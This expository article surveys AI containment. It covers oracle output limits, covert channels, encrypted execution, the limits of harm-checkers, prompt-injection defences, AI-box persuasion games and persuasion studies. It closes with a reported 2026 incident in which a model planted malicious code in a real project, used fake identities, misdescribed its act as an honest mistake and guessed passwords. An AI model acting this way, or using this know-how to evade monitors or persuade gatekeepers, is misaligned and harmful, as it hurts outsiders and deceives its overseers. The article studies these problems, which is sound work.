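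The same paper recommends checking a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot behave well just for the test, as a captive might when the guard is watching. If people check 1,000 answers this way and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the oracle answers wrongly less than about 0.3% of the time, however many questions they have asked. But this method works only for questions that people can eventually answer themselves, and it is likely to miss a single lie. If one answer in a million is false, a sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including it.

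### Counting what an oracle can send

Restricting the answers also makes it possible to calculate the maximum information an oracle can send. An oracle that must choose one of *N* possible answers sends at most log₂ *N* *bits*. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most one bit, which is enough to settle a choice between two options. Ten such answers carry at most ten bits, so they can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, messages.

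Allowing even slightly more varied answers quickly increases the information a system can send. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests allowing "undetermined" as a third answer besides yes and no, which raises the limit from one bit to about 1.58 bits per answer, so ten answers can distinguish 59,049 messages. A probability given to three decimal places has about a thousand possible values, so one such estimate can carry nearly as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, although users may then need fewer follow-up questions.

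The count of possible messages has to include everything about an answer that the oracle can vary. If it can reply either promptly or late, each yes-or-no answer can convey any of four messages, and ten answers can convey any of more than a million. The timing is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and the users can apply his remedy by releasing every answer at a fixed time, regardless of when the oracle produced it.

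An agent that writes code and email all day can send out far more information than an oracle that only answers yes-or-no questions. Suppose the agent writes 100,000 characters a day, using an alphabet of 64 symbols. Each character can carry up to six bits, so the agent can send at most 600,000 bits a day. An oracle that answered one question every minute, day and night, would need about 417 days to send as much. The agent could not use all of this capacity without looking odd, because most strings of characters are not plausible English or working code. But even at one bit per character it would send 100,000 bits a day, which is far too many for the limit to serve as a safeguard.

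A low limit on bits may not be a safeguard either. One bit cannot contain the design of a weapon, but it can answer the question "Shall we launch?" People questioning a lone oracle can at least control the stakes, because they decide how to act on each answer. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a sender and a receiver who are both strategic agents and share a way of coordinating. They can use their limited capacity for the facts that matter most, such as which of two damaging plans to carry out. Limiting how much information leaks therefore need not limit the worst harm correspondingly.

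Schroeder de Witt argued that learned AI agents naturally create this situation, because outsiders generally cannot predict or reproduce the conventions they have learned. How far this applies to a real system depends on whether a confederate exists. An isolated oracle whose only readers are suspicious scientists may have none, while an agent whose emails are read by other agents, perhaps including copies of the same model, has many potential confederates.

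### Why testing needs a box too

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out that developers learn about the abilities and aims of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, mainly by testing it. If the AGI is unsafe, running the tests that would show this may be unsafe too. This risk applies even to people who never intend to put a dangerous AI to work, because they still have to find out whether it is dangerous.

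One example is an AI that developers train to get high scores in the video game *Super Mario Bros*. To such an AI, a fault in the game's software is as much a part of the game as jumping. If exploiting a fault raises the score, the AI has a reason to exploit it, whether the fault is in the game or in the software around it. Its motive comes from its assigned goal, as it does for Tegmark's captive. But the captive knows it is confined, whereas this AI could break out of the game without knowing that it had crossed a limit.

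Babcock and colleagues required a container to do more than prevent the AI from escaping. It must also protect the test records, so that developers can see what the AI actually computed. It should include tripwires that stop the AI if it enters parts of the system it has no reason to use. Developers must be able to repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware afterwards and keep simultaneous tests from affecting one another. An air gap meets only some of these requirements, because it closes some channels but doesn't protect the records or the hardware.

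They knew of no software in 2016 that met all these requirements, but believed that developers could build it mostly from existing parts, in layers, so that a fault in one layer would not breach the whole container. They also graded containment measures by how much each one hinders work. Light measures are about as much trouble to use as an ordinary software library, medium ones noticeably slow the work, and heavy ones, such as limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers, severely reduce its usefulness. They thought light measures sufficient for the research of the time but probably not for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. The right container therefore depends on the AI's abilities, which developers may not know until they test it.

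### Running an AI in encrypted form

In 2010 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed confining an AI with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer process data that it cannot read. For example, someone who wants help adding 5 and 7 without revealing them can add a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second. The helper receives 105 and 207 and returns 312. The owner subtracts 300 to get 12, and the helper has learned neither original number. Craig Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes a scheme that extends this from addition to any computation.

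In Christiano's proposal, the AI runs under encryption, so its output is unreadable without the key. A checking program, also running under encryption, examines the output. People outside first decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the output passed. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else. As long as the encryption holds and the key stays secret, the computation's effects on the outside world cannot detectably depend on what the AI is computing. This would close even the covert channels that Lampson doubted anyone could list.

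The proposal requires a checker that someone would still have to invent. Christiano imagined asking the AI to design a second AI that was certifiably friendly to humans, and he agreed that certifying this was probably incredibly difficult. The method suits problems with a single answer that a program can verify. If several answers would pass, the AI can convey information by choosing among them. With 1,024 acceptable answers, the limit is again ten bits.

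Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is also very slow. *FHE can't save us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times ordinary computing, so a calculation that normally takes a day would take between almost three years and more than 2,700 years. One of the post's examples far exceeds that range. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes about nine seconds, billions of times longer than the nanoseconds needed for unencrypted ones. The post describes an eventual overhead of 10 to 100 times as possible on very optimistic assumptions, but argues that it probably wouldn't arrive soon enough and that companies probably wouldn't accept even that.

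*FHE can't save us* also warns that whoever held the key would decide whether to release a superintelligence. Several parties could share the key and the computation so that no single party had control, but by the post's estimate this would multiply the computation required by another hundred or more. A reader replied that shared computation could replace the encryption instead of adding to it, which would be far faster. Neither version suits an agent with a job, because somebody would have to decrypt every web search and order it sent.

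### Why no perfect harm-checker exists

Jailers might instead inspect a program in advance and run it only if it is harmless. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmless.

The proof builds on the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure answers this correctly in every case. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so no procedure can be right about every program.

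Alfonseca and colleagues reduced the question of harm to the question of halting:

1. Assume that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program on that input would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Nothing that *T* does can affect the outside world.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which first runs *T* on *I*. If *T* stops, *HaltHarm* goes on to a second part that harms humans. If *T* never stops, *HaltHarm* never reaches the second part.
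4. *HaltHarm* is therefore harmful exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
5. Ask the checker about *HaltHarm*. "Harmful" means that *T* stops, and "harmless" means that it runs for ever.
6. The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that nothing can do so, and therefore the perfect checker does not exist.

For example, *T* could search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. *HaltHarm* would then be harmful if and only if the conjecture were false, so a perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the program was safe.

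Alfonseca and colleagues got from this theorem to the claim in their paper's title by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, with the whole state of the world as its data. Predicting what the machine will do then includes all the cases that no checker can cover. They also defined containment strictly, as a control strategy that stops the machine from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not.

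### What the proof leaves possible

The proof does not depend on the captive's intelligence. *T* can be a very simple program, and *HaltHarm* has no goals and involves no deception. The theorem applies equally to phone apps, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people run billions of programs without formal proof of safety and are rightly confident in them for practical purposes. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but this doubt comes from their view of how such a machine might behave. The theorem gives no reason to think that a wider capability gap makes containment harder.

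The result also leaves particular cases open. *On Controllability of AI* describes powerful AI systems as uncontainable but concedes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". A program that adds two numbers and stops is clearly harmless. Harder cases can also be settled with work. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with *busy beavers*, very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method identifies them all. In 2021 they could report certainty only for programs with fewer than five internal states, and about 40 five-state programs were still in doubt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

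A checker can also refuse to run a program when it is unsure. The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, passes every harmless program and stops every harmful one. A checker that answers "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know", and blocks everything except the first, is consistent with the proof. Faced with *HaltHarm*, it could block any program that contains the harmful part. It would sometimes block a program that would never have reached that part, and the jailers would lose some useful work. Alfonseca and colleagues accepted approximate checking, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The error rate in practice and the amount of useful work lost are engineering questions.

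Physically isolating a program does not require predicting what it will do, and the proof itself assumes that such isolation is possible. In the second step, *T* can run without harming anyone because it cannot reach the outside world. The theorem therefore cannot show that a sealed box must leak, and the objection to a sealed box remains the one Chalmers raised, that it is of no use to anyone.

Time limits also help. Whether a program will stop within a billion steps is decidable, because a computer can run it for that many steps and check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues based their answer to the impossibility results on this fact. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They agreed that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for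 alignment after the fact, and recommended building AI from parts with proven properties and guaranteeing that it always stops.

An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each answer. In principle, someone could check its answer to every possible input, but the number of inputs doubles with each added bit. At 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore preferred to check each output as it appears. A *judge* program tests the output and, if it fails, replaces it with a harmless reply that has already passed. If the judge is correct, only outputs that pass get through.

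The guarantee weakens when the network becomes an agent. An agent calls the network in a loop, where each output leads to the next input, and the loop may never end even though every step does. Limiting the total number of steps guarantees that the agent stops. But Melo and colleagues also pointed out that the judge's approval applies only to single outputs. An agent might send a hundred messages that are harmless individually but harmful together. A judge for agents would have to consider the whole sequence, and the number of possible sequences grows with every step.

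Their scheme also assumes that a judge exists, and other recent theory suggests that building one may be the hardest part. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) studies filters that see a model's prompts and outputs but not its internal workings. It finds computational barriers to such filtering, even for filters that can do more than accept or refuse, and concludes that developers cannot align an AI by adding judgement from outside. This is compatible with Melo and colleagues' result. A correct judge would make the system safe, but one that works only from the outside may require too much computation to be practical. Because the barriers apply to filters that cannot see inside the model, they most clearly limit a customer or regulator who cannot inspect it, and less clearly limit its developer.

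*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a broader conclusion from the same classical theorems. It uses the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in ways that nobody can fully predict. But unpredictable behaviour can still be contained. A programmer may be unable to predict a chess program's next move, but can be sure it will be legal if the software accepts only legal moves.

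### A guarantee for agents that write code

Alfonseca and colleagues thought that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software has a desired property, worked only for programs too restricted to be useful with a superintelligence. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved a security property for a much less restricted class of programs. They addressed *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys an instruction contained in text it should only read, such as an incoming email. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every piece of data carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted". Anything computed from labelled data inherits the label, and the software that runs the agent can block secret values from outgoing messages.

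The central theorem concerns *noninterference*. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their secret data, the public results have the same probabilities in both, so an observer of those results learns nothing about the secrets. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, which covers every program in the language, including programs that the AI model writes while it works. This does not conflict with the halting problem, because the software follows the data as the code runs and blocks a forbidden transfer when one comes up, rather than trying to predict what new code will do.

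On a benchmark of simulated banking tasks, the protected agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs that included one. It still completed about as much work as CaMeL, a leading rival system, did with its policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's usefulness. The result covers only one set of banking tasks, and the attacks came from planted text rather than from a model trying to escape.

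The theorem also does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes, a gap that Lampson would have recognised. This may reveal about one bit of information per run. One bit is usually tolerable, but Garby and colleagues found that in CaMeL, software outside the protected part could repeat a run without limit and so leak the whole secret bit by bit. A guarantee of this kind covers only the parts of a system where information is tracked, and it enforces only the policy that somebody has written. Labels can keep a customer's bank balance out of an email to a stranger, but they do not show whether the advice in a permitted email is honest.

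## Experiments with people as gatekeepers

Software can control where an AI's email goes, but a person usually decides whether to act on the advice in it. People are therefore part of the containment, and critics of boxing have long considered them the weakest part. Since 2002, amateurs have tested this idea by role-playing the captive and the guard. More recently, social scientists have measured how much AI models can change the opinions of thousands of people, but those people were not acting as gatekeepers.

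### The AI-box games

In an AI-box experiment, one person plays a boxed AI and tries, by text alone, to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. Yudkowsky began playing this game in response to people who proposed keeping an AI boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly, and who could not imagine anything that would convince them against their will. He wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a mailing-list post, that the point was "to show that they are wrong".

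Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, and both men released him. According to his page on the games, he would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had refused. The players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours, not the five hours that Vice later described. A footnote in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives different stakes for what seems to be the second game, with $20 from the gatekeeper and nothing from Yudkowsky. Under both accounts, the gatekeeper ended up $20 worse off than if he had refused to release the AI.

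Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules for future players. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper anything of real value. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up, but may say no throughout. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends. A release counts only if the gatekeeper lets the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Accepting a design that a real AI could obviously use to escape does not count, so the game leaves out the danger from Alice, who carries out instructions she does not understand.

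Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, according to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*. He approached his opponents himself and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him and had to listen for at least two hours. The wiki says the two men talked their way out on "many - but not all" occasions, which is too vague to give a success rate for Corwin.

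Other players have had mixed results. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage described playing the two highest bidders to find out whether an earlier win had been skill or luck, and losing to both. By the end of 2013 Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses. Another player, lessdazed, collected written statements from gatekeepers before they played, and was not let out in the first game. The players then halved the wager because the result had depended on details they had not specified. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper who had expected to hold firm lost to somebody who lived in the same home, with no money at stake. The AI player in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

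### What a few private games can show

Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. He still persuaded some of them to let him out in a couple of hours of typed conversation. A gatekeeper's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the gatekeeper will hold firm.

Five games are too few to show how often gatekeepers give in. If Yudkowsky had the same chance in every game, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. He won both games with small stakes and only one of the three with large stakes. If his three wins were spread at random across the five games, they would include both small-stakes games 30% of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence that gatekeepers resist more when more money is at stake.

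Babcock and colleagues wrote that others had replicated Yudkowsky's result. They took this to suggest that an untrusted AI past some level of intelligence should not have two-way conversations with people. "Replicated" is too strong a word, since the other players chose their own opponents, stakes and time limits. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Yudkowsky has also kept his transcripts secret. He explained in July 2002 that people who read them would say that they would not have been convinced. The secrecy protects the lesson about overconfidence, but it also prevents anyone from learning what moved the gatekeepers or whether the players kept to the rules. A poster on a role-playing forum asked why anyone should believe that the games took place as described. Yudkowsky's losses are some reassurance, because a player who was fixing results with his opponents would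 be unlikely to choose to lose the two games with a lot of money on them.

The stakes were trivial compared with those in the imagined scenario. One gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in a later game wrote that he had gone in indifferent to the money and curious about the methods, and that he still favoured boxing an AI where it makes sense. Somebody who believed that a release might kill people would have a much stronger reason to refuse. But a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for years, possibly against something far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

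A sensible laboratory would not give one person sole control over the AI's release either. A commenter on one of the lost games said that he would respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and asking other people, which the rules forbid. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, another participant pointed out that many real prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few succeed, because they have to convince a system rather than one person. Byzantine Laser expected gatekeepers to fail much less often in groups of three or more, and suggested giving control of the outside connections to people who have little or no contact with the AI.

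How much a group of gatekeepers helps depends on whether its members would be persuaded by the same things. Suppose a captive has a 30% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, and three have to agree. The chance of persuading all three is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their decisions are independent, but stays at 30% if whatever persuades one persuades them all. In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee, but said he did not have time to run them.

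### How far AI models change people's minds

Controlled studies use real AI models and have large samples and comparison groups, which the games lack. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Earlier research had mostly compared AI with ordinary people recruited online. The researchers also recruited elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers, and offered the best performers up to £1,000.

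In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Relative to that group, the persuaders moved opinions by these amounts:

| Persuaders | Average shift (points out of 100) |
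|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Restricting the AI's replies had a clearer effect. Normally it answered almost at once, with 294 words on average. When the researchers cut its replies to about 55 words and delayed each by about a minute and a half, it lost its whole lead over the coached debaters.

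This is evidence that a narrow channel limits persuasion as well as leaks. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters were after weeks of preparation. The restriction would also make an AI less useful at work, where few people would put up with an assistant that took a minute and a half to write each short paragraph.

The fourth experiment measured what people did with their own money, so it is a closer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Its 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The AI outperformed trained humans, but the prediction is still open because giving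 such small sums to a good cause barely goes against a person's interests.

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This decay matters to a political campaign, which needs persuasion to last until polling day, but it is less reassuring for containment, because a gatekeeper could release the AI before the effect fades.

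### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

A guard who rated the case for release at 5 out of 100 and moved up by the average of 13 points would still be firmly against it. But a few people may move much further than the average, and persuading one of them may be enough to secure a release. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal they discussed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

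Those participants were free to change their minds and risked nothing by doing so. A guard has instructions and colleagues, and could lose their job. The guard's employer can also forbid staff to release the AI because of a conversation, however convincing, so a guard who came to agree with the AI would still have to break a rule to release it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people under such a rule.

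An AI model's success at changing people's opinions is also a poor predictor of its success at getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found no correlation between the two across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. In a second experiment, an approach that was among the best at changing attitudes was the worst at getting people to act. A developer who measured only opinions could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to get a guard to do something.

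A real guard would also know that the other party was an AI with an interest in the answer, but that knowledge may help less than one would hope. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied an AI shopping assistant that promoted sponsored products. When those products were labelled and shoppers were warned in advance, 55.5% still chose one, only slightly fewer than without the label and warning. When a search page only displayed the sponsored products prominently, about 22% chose one. But shoppers had little reason to resist, because a sponsored product may be good. The warning would be more useful to a guard with orders to refuse.

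### Working with an AI every day

The gatekeeper in the game knows it is a contest and only has to keep refusing until time runs out. An overseer at work may deal with the same AI for months and has to approve most of its requests, or the work stops. Familiarity could make the overseer easier to persuade, but an AI that has to hide its purpose may find few chances to pursue it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in daily use. In the study, 3,160 American voters received a general-purpose chatbot and had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified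 chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Salvi and colleagues also found that persuasion was less effective when concealed. When they told their shopping assistant to hide its intent, the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored product fell to 40.7%.

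Part of the explanation is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may have little effect. A typical hidden attempt included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

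The small effect may not hold for an AI at work. The voters chose what to talk about, but at work the task determines the topic, so an agent that needs wider access to finish can bring it up without seeming to change the subject. It may also approach people who never agreed to be gatekeepers, as one agent did when it pressured a software maintainer in a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

A smaller experiment within the same study is closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, instructed to present the subject either favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that hidden persuasion works better when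 the task itself raises the subject.

Velez and colleagues pointed out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. The game forbids this defence, but an employer can keep the logs and have them read by somebody who never talks to the AI. Participants with the secretly instructed chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the comparison group did and sent about as many messages. The researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the steady use is weak evidence that people would put up with such a chatbot by choice.

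### Whether people check less as they come to rely on an AI

If overseers checked less as their trust grew, an AI could gain influence without persuading anyone. Velez and colleagues found that average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before any hidden persuasion began. Participants who trusted it more seemed easier to persuade later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers did not measure how often people checked its answers, and people can trust a tool more because they have checked it and found it reliable.

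A more basic problem, which does not depend on long acquaintance, is that people may not notice when they are given false information. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much of a persuader's information was false and whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. People who cannot tell true claims from false ones as they read have to look them up. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At two minutes per claim, it would take well over an hour to verify what the AI had written in about a quarter of an hour.

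That gives a busy overseer a strong reason to check only a sample, but neither study shows that the sample shrinks over time. An employer could test this by planting known errors in an AI's work and comparing how many its overseers catch in their first week and in their twentieth. Airports similarly insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert.

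## Experiments on why AI models cross their limits

How closely an overseer must watch an AI depends partly on why it might cross a limit. The captive in the thought experiment wants to get out, but an AI could have other reasons. Suppose an agent that books venues for a company needs approval to spend more than £500, and it spends £900 without approval. It may have been seeking freedom or survival, and spent the money on something like its own computing time. It may have found no suitable venue for £500 and gone over the limit to finish the job. Or it may not have treated the limit as real or binding, perhaps because it thought the booking system was an exercise with play money.

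These are the escape, task and disbelief explanations. If a model seeks escape, it should cross limits even when doing so doesn't help with its work, and it should resist replacement by a successor that would do the work equally well. If it is focused on completing its task, it should cross a limit mainly when the limit blocks the task, and more often when the task is hard or impossible. If it disbelieves the limit, it should stop once somebody corrects it, and its actions should match what it says about the limit when asked.

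The explanations can also combine. A model focused on finishing a task may reason its way into disbelieving whatever obstructs it. The record of a single incident is therefore rarely enough to tell the explanations apart. Researchers can learn more by replaying the same situation many times with one thing changed, as they did after an incident in July 2026.

### What happened in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could hack by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual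 data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped every run within an hour.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of theirs.

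The worst behaviour occurred in one run, described in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), in which the task instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried approaches within the rules and failed. It then concluded that a machine in the test network would download software from a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it submitted malicious code to that project, whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

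Mythos 5 emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. After an outside developer warned them that the code was malicious, it created another false identity to vouch for the change. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The project never accepted the code. The model was still pressing the maintainers when the run ended, and it stopped only because it had used up its text allowance. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

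The agents used a connection that the institute had left open, so this was not a sandbox escape. AISI reported in August that no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. Anthropic later reviewed the eight other affected Mythos 5 runs, and XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. That is hard to reconcile with the August statement.

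Little else in the record suggests an attempt to escape. One possible exception is that an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. But these messages were about solving the exercise, and UK AISI concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its task.

The runs with flawed instructions fit that conclusion. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten such runs. But an impossible task cannot be the whole cause, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. Disbelief that the targets were real people may also have contributed, since Mythos 5 called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Nobody had told the model not to deceive people on the open internet.

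### Replaying the attack

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation in a simulation to find out how much the "personas" mattered. When the record of an agent's work grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Another AI model, with no internet connection, simulated everything the agent did next.

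The researchers ran each version 25 times and separately asked the model about the maintainer. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 additions it went on with the attack in every run.

Simple disbelief cannot account for this, because the model's answers improved and its actions did not. When the researchers also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, the number of runs in which Mythos 5 continued fell from 25 to 3 out of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues found those three runs concerning, and with only 25 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Mythos 5 apparently did not treat harm to a stranger as a reason to stop, but it usually stopped when told to. Disbelief therefore remains a possible explanation only if the model doubted that the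 limit was binding, rather than that the victims were real.

Mythos 5's reasons were often poor. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that the maintainer could not be real because a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real outsider. It even cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, though Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June of that year.

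Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were merely careless, some should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Lack of ability is not a good explanation either, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. They suspected that the motive was finishing the task, but acknowledged that their evidence was indirect and came largely from what the models wrote about themselves.

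Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

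Anthropic ran its own replays, and Bot Mutiny reports the results:

| Starting point | Change to the record | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Its earlier reasoning noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The record showed that the developers were real | Stopped by itself in 5% |

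Anthropic suggested that "momentum" builds up once an attack has begun. This fits the institute's replays, which also started late and where the facts about the maintainer also had no effect. But the early and late edits differed in content as well as timing. The early edit added a thought about harm to the model's own reasoning, while the late edit changed the evidence the model saw. Either difference could explain why only the early edit worked.

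Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen such social engineering against real people in an earlier incident or internal test. It considered the overreach somewhat less serious than in another Mythos 5 case, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions made it almost impossible for those methods to succeed. It also said the safeguards on its publicly released Fable 5 model would have flagged the behaviour at once.

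### Different models, different reasons

That other Mythos 5 case was one of four in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic assessed the four cases in September 2026 and found no sign in any of them that the model had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The models in the Hugging Face incident that summer were also working on an assigned cybersecurity evaluation. This is fairly good evidence against an escape motive, since the models had open connections and many hours to use them. It is not conclusive, because a model does not always write down everything that influences it.

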